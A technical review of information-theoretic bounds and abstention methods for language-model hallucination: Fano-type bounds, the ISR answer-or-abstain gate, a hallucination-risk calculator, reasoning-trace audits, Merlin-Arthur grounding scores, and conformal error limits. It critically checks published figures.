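The half-entropy bound is much less useful when many answers remain possible. If all 50 words are still equally likely, the bound is 2.8, but no error rate can exceed 1. Another bound, 1 − e^(−H(V|Y)) with the entropy in nats, gives exactly 98% here. *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* makes the same comparison for any number of answers. For the coin flip, however, this second bound gives 13%, which is worse than the half-entropy bound's 10%. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list both bounds and derive generally tighter ones from other measures of entropy.

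#### A language model need not be the best decoder

All these upper limits assume that the decoder makes the best possible use of its input. But a language model outputs the word with the highest logit, which is not necessarily the most probable answer given its hidden state.

Hu and Xing also work out the possible error rates of other classifiers. If a classifier with two possible outputs predicts a fair coin flip and 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, it is wrong either 3.1% to 3.8% of the time or 96.2% to 96.9% of the time. If no uncertainty remains, its error rate is either 0% or 100%. A classifier with a 100% error rate always swaps the two labels, which makes it the two-answer version of the clockwise model.

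A researcher could make the upper limits apply by replacing each output with the correct answer that most often goes with it. This would fix the label-swapping classifier. But finding the replacements requires labelled examples, and the researcher could use those same examples to measure the model's original error rate without information theory.

### The cost of moving a probability

Bits-to-trust, a budget that Karim and colleagues propose, measures how far evidence has to move a model's probabilities. Let Q be the model's output probabilities without the evidence and P its probabilities with it. For the event A that the model gives the correct answer, Q(A) = q is the pseudo-prior and P(A) = p is the success probability with the evidence. If we split the sum in KL(P‖Q) into outcomes inside and outside A, we get

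KL(P‖Q) = KL(Ber(p)‖Ber(q)) + p KL(P_in‖Q_in) + (1 − p) KL(P_out‖Q_out).

Here P_in and Q_in are the probabilities of the outcomes inside A, rescaled to add up to 1, and P_out and Q_out are the same for the outcomes outside A. The last two terms are never negative, so

KL(P‖Q) ≥ KL(Ber(p)‖Ber(q)).

Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.9 therefore requires at least 2.38 nats, the divergence calculated earlier for this pair. It requires exactly 2.38 nats if the probabilities of all the wrong answers shrink in the same proportion. If the wrong answer "banana" has a probability of 0.6 without the evidence and all of the remaining 0.1 with the evidence, the information required rises to 2.42 nats.

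Fano's inequality is a special case, because mutual information is itself a KL divergence. The event that V and Y match has probability 1 − ε under their joint distribution, and would have probability 1/M if they were independent and the answers equally likely. The bound then becomes

I(V;Y) ≥ KL(Ber(1 − ε)‖Ber(1/M)),

and an identity in Sason and Verdú shows that the right-hand side equals Fano's expression. For 50 words, raising accuracy from 2% to 43% costs 1 nat.

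Like Fano's inequality, the bound gives only a necessary condition. Suppose apple is correct, and apple and banana each have a probability of 0.05 without the evidence. If the evidence raises banana to 0.9 and shrinks everything else in proportion, the divergence is again 2.38 nats. That is large enough for 90% reliability, but the model now favors the wrong answer, and apple's probability has dropped to 0.5%.

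### The Expectation-level Decompression Law

*Predictable Compression Failures: Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate* (Chlon, Karim and Chlon, 2025) extends this bound to prompts that contain several passages of evidence. A model's answer may depend on the order of the passages even when the order should not matter. For each ordering π, let S_π be the model's output probabilities, and let S̄ be their average over the orderings. Let P be a reference distribution describing how the answers should be distributed. The information budget, Δ̄, is the average of KL(P‖S_π) over the orderings.

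The law follows in two steps. The first uses convexity: averaging the model's probabilities before taking the divergence can only lower the result. Suppose P gives the correct answer a probability of 1, while the model gives it 0.8 in one ordering and 0.2 in the other. The two divergences are 0.22 and 1.61 nats, with an average of 0.92. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The second step applies the Bernoulli bound to an event A with probability p under P and q̄ under S̄. Together they give

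Δ̄ ≥ KL(P‖S̄) ≥ KL(Ber(p)‖Ber(q̄)).

For p above q̄, the right-hand side grows with p, so a given budget allows p to rise only to some maximum, p_max. The probability of failure, 1 − p, is then at least 1 − p_max. These are the limits when q̄ is 0.1. The values of p_max come from Chlon and colleagues, and the failure limits follow from the same inequality:

| Budget (nats) | p_max | Lowest possible failure probability | Highest possible failure probability |
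|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.689 | 31.1% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 0.951 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 1.000 | 0% | 100% |

The last column is always 100% because lowering p from 0.1 to 0 takes only 0.11 nats. A larger budget makes a lower failure probability possible but doesn't rule out a high one. Chlon and colleagues call 1 − p_max the "Risk-of-Hallucination" and describe it as the residual risk implied by the budget. With a budget of 2 nats, the law implies only that the risk is at least 4.9%, but their wording could suggest that it is at most 4.9%.

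They also derive a formula for events that the model considers very unlikely, but it slightly overstates the information needed. They state that reaching a probability of 1 − ε takes at least (1 − ε) ln(1/q̄) nats, apart from an error that vanishes as q̄ approaches 0. This omits the term −h(ε), which does not vanish. With q̄ = 0.001 and a target probability of 90%, the formula gives 6.22 nats, but 5.89 are enough.

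#### Whose success probability?

In the decompression law, p is the event's probability "under the reference distribution", as a 2026 version of the paper states, and q̄ is the model's average probability for the event. The failure probabilities in the table are therefore not the model's. In the bits-to-trust bound, however, P contains the model's own probabilities when it has the evidence, so p is the model's success probability.

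In their experiments, Chlon and colleagues take the reference from the correct labels. The event is that the answer is correct, so p is 1, apart from a tiny adjustment to avoid zeros. The budget is the average of −ln q over the orderings, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This average is always at least −ln q̄, the budget required for p = 1. Before the algorithm caps large values, p_max is therefore always 1 and the lowest possible failure probability is always zero.

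A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in every ordering has a budget of 0.11 nats, and a model that gives it 0.1 has a budget of 2.30 nats. If they sample their answers, the first is wrong 10% of the time and the second 90%, but the law sets a minimum error rate of zero for both. The worse model also has the larger budget. This is a problem for the gate that Chlon and colleagues built on the law, because it lets a model answer only when its budget is large enough.

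## Tests of information-budget gates and audits

A large enough information budget makes a reliable answer possible but does not guarantee one. A score based on the budget could still help separate right answers from wrong ones, but only experiments can show whether it does. Researchers have used such scores in a gate that decides whether a model should answer, a public calculator of hallucination risk, and an audit of written reasoning.

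### The answer-or-abstain gate

The gate is meant for questions that come with several passages of evidence. Chlon and colleagues describe it in these steps:

1. Shuffle the passages several times (six in the main test) and run the model on each ordering.
2. For each ordering, record q, the probability the model gives to a chosen event, such as the correct answer.
3. Calculate the budget, which is the average over the orderings of ln(P(y)/S(y)). Here P(y) is the probability of the outcome y under a reference distribution, and S(y) is its probability under the model. A single ordering can contribute at most 6 nats.
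4. Calculate the bits-to-trust, which is the cost of moving the lowest q to the target success rate.
5. Divide the budget by the bits-to-trust. If this Information Sufficiency Ratio (ISR) is at least 1, the model answers. Otherwise it abstains.

With a target of 95% and a lowest q of 0.10, the bits-to-trust is 1.99 nats, so a budget of 2 nats is just enough for an answer. If the lowest q is 0.02, the bits-to-trust rises to 3.52 nats. The same budget then gives an ISR of 0.57, so the model abstains.

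Shuffling the passages addresses a real problem, since their order can change a model's answer. The size of the effect is less clear. For Qwen2-7B, Chlon and colleagues report that the average gap between one ordering's probability and the mean over orderings grows by 0.377 for each unit increase in ln n, where n is the number of passages. From 3 to 60 passages, that would add 1.13 to the gap. But the average gap between a probability and its mean cannot exceed 0.5, so the slope can't be in the units given. The slopes for larger models are much smaller and plausible. For GPT-4.1-mini, the slope of 0.0082 implies an increase of 0.025 over the same range.

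### The 528-question audit

Chlon and colleagues tested the gate on 528 held-out questions, using Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets. They fixed the threshold at 1 and chose the other settings before scoring. The model abstained on 24.1% of the questions and was right on 80.5% of those it answered. They report a hallucination rate of nearly 0%, with a confidence interval of 0.0% to 0.7%.

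The 2026 version of the paper addresses the apparent conflict between these figures by defining hallucination and accuracy separately, so that a wrong answer does not always count as a hallucination. An abstention rate of 24.1% leaves about 401 answers, and at 80.5% accuracy, about 78 of them were wrong. For a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, the relevant error rate is 19.5% of the answers given, or about 15% of all questions.

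The 0.7% limit also depends on which questions are counted. The 95% Wilson interval for zero hallucinations has an upper limit of 0.72% if all 528 questions are counted and 0.95% if only the 401 answers are. The published figure therefore appears to include the roughly 127 questions on which the model abstained and could not have hallucinated. The accuracy interval, 76.8% to 83.8%, is also slightly narrower than the 76.4% to 84.1% that 401 answers would give.

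Another headline result is a "boundary alignment" of 96.2%, meaning that decisions to answer or abstain nearly always matched what the ISR threshold predicts. Chlon and colleagues call this a calibration check and point out that a circular measure would have scored 100%. But agreement with the threshold doesn't show that the threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. Showing that would require knowing how accurate the model would have been on the questions it skipped, which the 2025 version does not report. If it would also have been right on 80.5% of those, the gate did no better than abstaining at random.

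### What the printed rule does

Chlon and colleagues take their reference distribution from the correct labels, so with a single ordering, the budget is −ln q. For a target of 95%, the gate behaves as follows:

| Model's probability for the correct answer | Budget (nats) | Bits-to-trust (nats) | ISR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.10 | Answer |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | Answer |
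| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.40 | Answer |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.017 | 6.3 | Answer |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.24 | Abstain |

The gate lets the model answer when it is almost certainly wrong and makes it abstain when it is almost certainly right. This happens because −ln q is the cost of raising the probability of the correct answer from q to 1, while the bits-to-trust is the cost of moving it from q to 0.95. Going all the way to 1 costs more than stopping at 0.95, unless q is already so high that 1 is closer. We can find the crossing point by setting the two costs against each other. The budget is at least the bits-to-trust when

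0.05 ln(q/(1 − q)) ≤ h(0.05) = 0.199,

which means that q/(1 − q) is at most 53, or that q is at most 0.981. The 6-nat cap adds an exception at the other end. Below a q of about 0.0015, the capped budget is too small, and the model abstains.

Adding more orderings does not fix this. If q is 0.10 in all six orderings, the ISR is 1.15 and the model answers. If q is 0.90 in five orderings and 0.10 in the sixth, the average budget is 0.47 nats, but the bits-to-trust depends on the lowest q and is 1.99 nats. The ISR is then 0.24, so the model abstains. The printed rule can therefore detect disagreement between orderings, which may be a useful warning sign, but it lets a consistently wrong model answer.

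The underlying problem is that a budget based on the correct label measures how far the model is from the truth. This is information the model lacks, but the gate treats it as information the model has.

#### Two directions for the same budget

The gate in the experiments may not have followed the printed rule. An appendix to the paper lists budgets for eight values of the average q that rise from 0.83 nats at a q of 0 to 2.95 nats at a q of 1. With the correct label as the reference, they should fall from the cap of 6 nats to 0. In this table the gate sensibly abstains at low q and answers at high q, but it already answers at an average q of 0.167, with a target of 95%. If q is the probability of a correct answer, such a model would be right about one time in six when sampling its output. The paper's definitions don't explain how these budgets were produced.

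The same uncertainty affects an experiment that varied the amount of supporting evidence. Each question had four passages, of which zero to three supported the answer. Going from no supporting passages to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and cut hallucinations by 17.6 points. In the 2025 version, the budget rose by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, and the correlation between support and budget was 0.80, but in the 2026 version the correlation is −0.80.

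The printed rule implies that the budget falls as support is added, because support raises the probability of the correct answer and so reduces −ln q. If it does fall, the prompts with the largest budgets have the least support and the most hallucinations, whereas the original claim was that more information in the budget leads to fewer hallucinations. The finding that supporting passages help is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on the budget.

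#### Scope and the need for a verifier

The 2026 version of *Predictable Compression Failures* makes narrower claims. The original subtitle was "Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate", and the new one refers to "Evidence-Grounded Binary Adjudication". According to the paper's lay summary in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, the method is for tasks with checkable answers, such as yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and pass-or-fail tests, and is not meant to solve hallucination in open-ended writing.

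This restriction makes the event well defined, but it does not supply the reference distribution. Someone who already has the correct label doesn't need a gate, and a verifier that can check answers immediately can reject the wrong ones. The algorithm also allows an estimated reference, but then the quality of the decisions depends on the estimator, and the results for labelled questions may not apply.

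A proof in the 2026 appendix describes an ISR of at least 1 as passing "the minimum-budget certification test". "Certification" is too strong, because the decompression law gives only a necessary condition.

### The public risk calculator

The best-known application of these ideas was a calculator in leochlon's *hallbayes*, a public code repository. It took a prompt and returned a hallucination risk and a decision to answer or refuse. The calculator compared a model's response to the full prompt with the model's responses to weakened versions, such as one with the evidence erased. It was originally described as providing a bounded hallucination risk.

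It reported 1 − p_max as a bound. This is the lowest failure probability that the decompression law allows, but a user who sees "risk bound" will probably think it is the highest.

Examples of its output survive in a tutorial for Haystack, an open-source toolkit for building applications with language models. In deepset's *Calculating a Hallucination Score with the OpenAIChatGenerator*, GPT-4o answers questions about Nobel Prize winners:

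| Question | Evidence in the prompt | Budget (nats) | ISR | "Risk bound" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 physics prize | None | 8.21 | 4.3 | 0.000 | Answer |
| 2019 physics prize | Names of the 2019 winners | 12.00 | 6.3 | 0.541 | Answer |
| 2022 physics prize | Names of the 2019 winners | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.000 | Refuse |

The decisions are all reasonable, and both answers about 2019 are correct. But adding the correct names to the prompt raised the "risk bound" from 0% to 54.1%, even though the budget also went up, and the calculator's decision was still to answer. One correct answer doesn't prove that the 54.1% was wrong, but a larger budget should never raise the bound unless the prior has changed.

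The calculator seems to have used two different priors in the second example. The bits-to-trust was 1.8947 nats, which is exactly the information needed to reach 95% from a prior of 1/9. With that prior, 12 nats would be far more than enough for certainty, and the bound would be 0. A bound of 0.541 requires a prior of about 10⁻¹². Probably GPT-4o never answered without the evidence, and the code replaced the resulting prior of zero with 1/9 in one formula and with a tiny constant in the other. The budget of exactly 12.0000 nats also looks like a cap rather than a measurement.

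The printed explanations label each outcome "answer" or "refuse", which suggests that the budget measured how much the evidence raised the model's probability of answering. If so, the budget is not directly connected to whether the answer is true. A prompt that falsely listed Marie Curie as the 2019 winner could raise GPT-4o's probability of answering by just as much, and the calculator would then report the same budget for the wrong answer.

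In early online discussions of the calculator, programmers also complained that neither its code nor the paper behind it showed that it could predict hallucinations. One noticed that the paper specified text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model deprecated in 2023, for its experiments. The 528-question audit partly answers the first complaint, but it tested the gate and not the calculator.

deepset never adopted the calculator into the main Haystack toolkit, and has since archived the experimental package that contained it. By March 2026, the front page of the original repository no longer documented it either. leochlon now offers a tool called Berry there, which checks the claims of coding assistants against cited evidence. Berry includes a trace-budget audit like the one that Karim and colleagues tested.

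### Auditing reasoning traces

The trace audit checks whether each step of a model's written reasoning has support in the text it cites. Karim and colleagues have the model write its reasoning as a list of claims, each with the passages it relies on and, optionally, a stated confidence. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that each claim follows from the text, once with the full text (p₁) and once with the cited passages blanked out (p₀, the pseudo-prior for the claim).

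The audit passes a claim if the observed change is at least as large as the change needed to reach a target τ:

KL(Ber(p₁)‖Ber(p₀)) ≥ KL(Ber(τ)‖Ber(p₀)).

In the general definition, the target is the model's stated confidence in the claim. The experiments used a fixed target, usually 0.75.

The first test used synthetic tasks like the KEY1 task, with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 300 prompts at each distance. At a distance of 2,048 tokens, the model was right on 99.5% of the traces that passed the audit and 63.7% of the traces it flagged. These percentages imply roughly 200 passed traces with one error and 90 flagged traces with about 33 errors. The audit therefore flagged nearly every error, but most of the traces it flagged were correct.

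The audit was much less useful at 1,024 tokens. It flagged about 45% of the traces, but 97.0% of those were correct, compared with 98.3% accuracy on all prompts.

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The answers often require inference, so the verifier judged whether the evidence supported an answer, not whether the text literally stated it. To pass, a trace had to meet the target under each of four ways of removing the evidence. Of 369 traces, 78 (21.1%) passed. The model was right on 83.3% of these, compared with 61.5% of the rest. Because so few traces passed, the 83.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 90%, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute to chance. The gap was 20.6 points in a variant with retrieval and 23.2 points in one with checkpointing.

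### When the pseudo-prior cancels

These results show that the audit's score predicts errors, but they do not show that the information budget is the reason, since the budget has no effect on the decision in most cases.

To see why, hold p₀ fixed and treat the divergence KL(Ber(p)‖Ber(p₀)) as a function of p. Its slope is

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

which is positive when p is above p₀ and negative when p is below it. The divergence is therefore zero at p₀ and grows steadily in both directions. Suppose that the evidence raises the verifier's probability, so that p₁ is above p₀, and that the target is also above p₀. Both p₁ and τ then lie on the side where the divergence increases with p. The divergence for p₁ is at least as large as the one for τ exactly when p₁ is at least as large as τ. The test reduces to

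p₁ ≥ τ,

and the pseudo-prior drops out. With a target of 0.75, a claim whose probability is 0.80 with the evidence passes whether it was 0.01 or 0.70 without it.

The pseudo-prior matters in only two other situations. One is when it is already above the target. If the verifier gives a claim a probability of 0.90 without the evidence and 0.92 with it, the observed change is 0.002 nats, while moving from 0.90 to the target of 0.75 would take 0.092 nats. The audit therefore flags the claim, which may be reasonable, since the cited passages barely changed the probability.

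In the other situation, the evidence lowers the probability, and the test can go badly wrong because KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.2 and the target is 0.75. The observed change is 0.193 nats and the required change is 0.131 nats, so the claim passes even though the evidence lowered its probability to 20%. Adding the condition p₁ ≥ τ would remove all such false passes.

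For a target of 0.75, a false pass requires a pseudo-prior p₀ of at least 0.32, because below that even a fall from p₀ to 0 is too small to pass. On QuALITY, the average pseudo-prior with all evidence removed was 0.036, so at most 11% of the traces can have had a pseudo-prior of 0.32 or more. For the other 89% or more, the audit under that method of removal was only a check of whether p₁ reached 0.75.

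The choice of null mattered somewhat more. The share of QuALITY traces that passed was 22.8% when Karim and colleagues removed all the evidence, 26.0% when they masked the cited passages, 27.4% when they redacted them and 29.3% when they deleted them. Comparing p₁ alone with the target would give the same share under every null, so some traces must have had a high pseudo-prior or have passed because the evidence lowered the verifier's probability. Requiring a pass under every null removes some of these cases, but a claim can still pass falsely if the evidence lowers its probability relative to all of them.

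The cancellation also explains why the choice of null never changed a decision in Karim and colleagues' separate synthetic audit, which used 200 traces at each distance. The average pseudo-priors were between 0.10 and 0.36, well below the target of 0.75, so the null could not have affected the decision for typical traces.

How close p₁ was to the target affected whether traces passed. With 512 tokens of filler, the average p₁ was 0.756 and 66% of the traces passed. With 1,024 tokens, the average was 0.728 and none passed. With 2,048 tokens, it was 0.841 and all passed, although the longest prompts would not normally be the easiest to verify. A small shift in the verifier's confidence around 0.75 was enough to flip the result for every trace.

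### Using the scores as predictors

The trace audit's score clearly predicts errors on QuALITY and on the long synthetic prompts, although no theorem guarantees that it will. Its target is a threshold for the verifier's confidence in a claim, not an error rate, so the accuracy of final answers at a given target has to be measured. When Karim and colleagues raised the target on QuALITY from 0.65 to 0.80, accuracy on the passed traces rose only from 83.5% to 87.9%, while the share of traces that passed fell from 24.7% to 15.7%.

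The most important comparison that Karim and colleagues do not report is with the verifier's confidence alone, p₁. Since the test mostly reduces to p₁ ≥ τ, a plain threshold on p₁ might separate right and wrong answers just as well, without the extra run that each null requires. Even then, the pseudo-prior p₀ could still help identify claims that the verifier would accept without the cited passages, since a high p₁ combined with a high p₀ suggests that acceptance does not depend on the citation. According to the audit paper, passing the audit does not show that the written reasoning matches the model's actual computation, because a model can produce a well-supported justification after the fact.

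The evidence for the gate is weaker. The 2025 version leaves out comparisons with other error detectors and curves showing how accuracy changes as the model abstains more often. Chlon and colleagues argue that these measure detection after the fact, while their aim is to budget information in advance. But a gate that decides whether to release an answer is useful only if the answers it releases are more accurate than the ones it holds back. Researchers could test this by letting the model answer all of the same 528 questions, ranking the answers by ISR, and comparing the result with rankings by the model's confidence and by its agreement across orderings. They would have to calculate the ISR without the correct labels, as in actual use.

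## Grounding scores and error bounds from held-out data

Other methods start from errors counted on labelled examples. The Merlin-Arthur protocol uses these counts to compute a lower bound on the information a model draws from a document. Count-based and conformal methods use them to compute an upper bound on the error rate of future answers.

### The Merlin-Arthur protocol

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. A correct answer may still come from the model's training or from a lucky guess, and accuracy alone can't show which. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, test for this with a game for three players:

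- **Arthur** is the language model. It gets a question and a document, and either answers or abstains.
- **Merlin** hides part of the document but keeps the evidence for the correct answer.
- **Morgana** hides that evidence and leaves text that still looks relevant.

Arthur does not know which of the other two prepared the document. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's blog post about the work, gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter after 15 working days. The contract requires written notice within ten days. If Morgana hides the ten-day limit, only the requirement for written notice remains, and a careless model answers that the notice was in time.

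Merlin and Morgana are search procedures, not trained models. A method called AtMan hides one sentence at a time and measures how much this changes the probability Arthur assigns to the correct answer. Merlin then hides the sentences that affect this probability least, and Morgana hides those that affect it most. During training, each hid 60% of the document, and Arthur learned from the original document and both masked versions.

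*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) develops the protocol for two-class classifiers and tests it on images. It also explains why a helpful party is not enough. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana prevents this by showing Arthur a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, which he would classify as an island.

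### From two error rates to bits

Completeness is how often Arthur is right when given Merlin's selection. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur give a wrong answer. The corresponding error rates, ε_c and ε_s, are each measured on the class where that rate is highest.

Suppose completeness and soundness are both 90%, with 100 inputs in each class. Merlin finds evidence that convinces Arthur of the first class in at least 90 of the inputs that belong to it. Morgana finds such evidence in at most 10 of the inputs that belong to the second class. Of the 100 inputs with convincing evidence, up to 10% therefore point to the wrong class. Adding the 10% of cases where Merlin fails gives a combined error rate of 20%. In general,

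ε = ε_c + ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

With two equally likely classes, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. At a combined error rate of ε, at most h(ε) bits remain on average, so the certified information is at least 1 − h(ε) bits. This lower bound is 0.71 bits at an error rate of 5% and 0.28 bits at 20%.

Open-ended questions do not have two classes, so Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and everything else as the other. The correct class is then the same for every question, so its entropy is zero and there is no bit to certify. The formula makes sense if a coin flip decides whether Merlin or Morgana prepares the document, which fits a footnote in the paper about using Merlin's and Morgana's selections to compute the bound. The bit is then whether the evidence is present, and Arthur reveals it by answering or abstaining. Fano's inequality for two equally likely options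 gives the same expression, 1 − h(ε).

On this reading, a score of 0.6 means 0.6 bits of information about whether the document contained the evidence. Parcalabescu instead describes the score as "the share of the answer that provably came from the document provided". An answer chosen from 50 equally likely candidates contains 5.64 bits, and the score does not measure how many of those bits came from the document.

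### Results on question answering and legal files

According to Parcalabescu, the experiments now cover five question-answering benchmarks (SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) and models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Training with Merlin and Morgana reduced wrong answers under insufficient context by up to 35 percentage points compared with the original instructed model, and by 18 to 20 points compared with standard training. The grounding score rose by up to 0.38, reaching 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings. Accuracy on the unaltered documents was about the same as with standard training.

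The January 2026 version of the paper covers three of the benchmarks and reports a wider range, with 25 to 60 points fewer wrong answers than the instructed model and 2 to 50 fewer than standard training. It counts errors for the score only on questions that Arthur answers correctly from the original document. The last column below applies the formula to the published percentages for Llama-3.2-1B:

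| Benchmark | Training | Completeness | Soundness | Published score | Recomputed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | None | 98% | 89% | 0 | 0.47 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Standard | 99% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 99% | 96% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | None | 93% | 35% | 0 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA | Standard | 98% | 26% | 0 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 90% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
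| TriviaQA | None | 99% | 95% | 0 | 0.68 |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 99% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 99% | 91% | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Both scores show a strong result on HotpotQA. Soundness rose from 26% to 90% even though this benchmark has no unanswerable questions from which a model could learn to abstain. On TriviaQA, however, standard and Merlin-Arthur training have the same completeness and soundness but published scores of 0.03 and 0.29, a difference that rounding can't explain. Unlike HotpotQA, the other two benchmarks include unanswerable questions, so the published scores may use the error rate for the worse class, as the definitions require, while the percentages are averages. Whatever the reason, nobody can reproduce the TriviaQA gain from the percentages.

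Parcalabescu also reports a test on German environmental and administrative law, with 100 questions about a pipeline project. Of these, 22 could not be answered from the case file. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the protocol recognised 20 of these as unanswerable, compared with 11 for the same model without the protocol and 16 for each of the three best frontier systems. With so few questions, the lead over the frontier systems could be chance (p = 0.24 on Fisher's exact test), but the lead over the same model without the protocol is unlikely to be. The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts in total and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15, but Opus was the most accurate overall, so the trained model must have abstained on a fair number of questions that could be answered from the case file.

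### What the score certifies

The score is an average over a test set. Two error rates cannot show whether a particular answer came from its document, although Parcalabescu writes that such a score "applies to a single answer after the fact". The closest result in the original theory is a lemma by Wäldchen and colleagues. If Merlin's selections indicate the right class 95% of the time on average, then at least 75% of them do so more than 80% of the time, but the lemma does not identify which ones.

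The score also does not limit errors, because it is calculated from error rates. The version restricted to correctly answered questions gives no information about the rest. After Merlin-Arthur training, Llama-3.2-1B answered only 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and this score would be the same if it had answered 90% correctly. A well-grounded answer can also be false if the document it relies on is false.

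The definition of soundness matters too. In the January version, Arthur is sound on Morgana's document if it abstains or answers correctly. Under this definition, a model that had memorised every answer would have perfect completeness and soundness, and would score the full bit without reading anything. Parcalabescu therefore uses a stricter definition, under which Arthur must abstain on Morgana's document.

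### Whether a weak Merlin or Morgana is safe

A 40-sentence document has over a trillion possible selections of sentences, so searching them all for the best evidence to hide would take too long. AtMan approximates this search. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agree closely with exhaustive search where the team could check, and argues that the approximation can only make the bound more conservative.

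This is true of Merlin. If Merlin hides a sentence that Arthur needs, completeness falls and so does the score.

A weak Morgana usually has the opposite effect and inflates the score. Suppose completeness is 90% and the best possible Morgana would fool Arthur 20% of the time. The combined error rate is then 28%, which certifies 0.14 bits. If the actual Morgana fools Arthur only half as often, the measured rate ε_s is 10% and the score doubles to 0.28 bits. The full theorem corrects for this by dividing ε_s by α, Morgana's success rate at finding convincing evidence relative to Merlin's. If α is one half, the score returns to 0.14 bits. Deiseroth and colleagues instead assume that Morgana is at least as strong as Merlin and set α to 1. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on the same theory, notes that its idealised guarantee requires Arthur and Morgana to play optimally.

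Under the stricter definition of soundness, the direction of the error in the score depends on how Morgana fails. If she leaves the deciding clause in place, Arthur answers correctly but loses credit because he didn't abstain, so the score is too low. If she hides so much that the gap is obvious, Arthur can easily abstain, so the score is too high.

The simplified formula also assumes that convincing evidence is about equally spread out in both classes. Wäldchen and colleagues measure departures from this assumption with a factor κ that multiplies ε_s. They construct a set of images with κ = 6 in which each feature appears equally often in both classes and is therefore uninformative, yet Arthur fails on only one image in seven. With κ = 6, completeness and soundness of 90% give no guarantee. Deiseroth and colleagues set κ to 1, arguing that strong imbalance is negligible in ordinary question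 answering, but they do not measure it.

### Upper limits from counting errors

A user who wants an upper limit on the error rate can get one from labelled examples that played no part in building the system. If the true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 401 answers, as in the test of the answer-or-abstain gate, this chance falls to 5% when ε is 0.74%. So if all 401 answers are right, the error rate is at most about 0.75%, with 95% confidence. (The 0.95% quoted earlier for the same count is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is wider.)

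When n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3/n. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 answers without a mistake, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. When there are some errors, the Clopper-Pearson limit is the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing that few errors or fewer. About 78 of the gate's 401 answers were wrong, so the limit is about 23%.

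This calculation requires correct labels, independent examples from the same distribution as future questions, and an unchanged system. It does not need hidden states, a reference distribution or a pseudo-prior. The requirement for an unchanged system is easy to overlook when a provider updates a model. In the legal test, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 of the 22 unsettled questions, and its successor, Opus 5, recognised 6.

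### Choosing when to answer

A system that may abstain needs two measures, coverage and selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers and selective risk as its average loss on those questions, which is the error rate if a wrong answer counts as 1 and a correct one as 0. Usually the system computes an uncertainty score and answers when the score is below a threshold.

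Choosing the threshold and bounding the error rate on the same data makes the bound too optimistic, because some threshold may look good by luck. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among all the thresholds considered. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, and the upper limit on the error rate after 401 answers without an error rises from 0.74% to 1.5%. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, use a Clopper-Pearson limit with this kind of correction for a system that checks quotations from the Qur'an and hadiths. The system compares seven sets of model outputs and abstains when they disagree too much.

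The guarantee holds whether the uncertainty score is an information budget, the model's confidence or a random number. A poor score lowers coverage because few thresholds pass the test, and with a useless score the system may never answer.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to build sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. In the KEY1 task, a researcher could run 99 labelled prompts, record the surprisal of each correct word (the negative log of the probability the model gives it), and take the 90th smallest value as a cutoff. For a new prompt, the set contains every candidate word whose surprisal is at or below the cutoff. If the new prompt comes from the same source, the surprisal of its correct word is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the set includes that word at least 90% of the time.

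A set of answers is less useful than a single answer, since a set of all 50 words is never wrong but doesn't rule any word out. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that most conformal work on language generation has produced sets of responses. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that keeps a single answer but makes its claims less specific until they meet a correctness guarantee.

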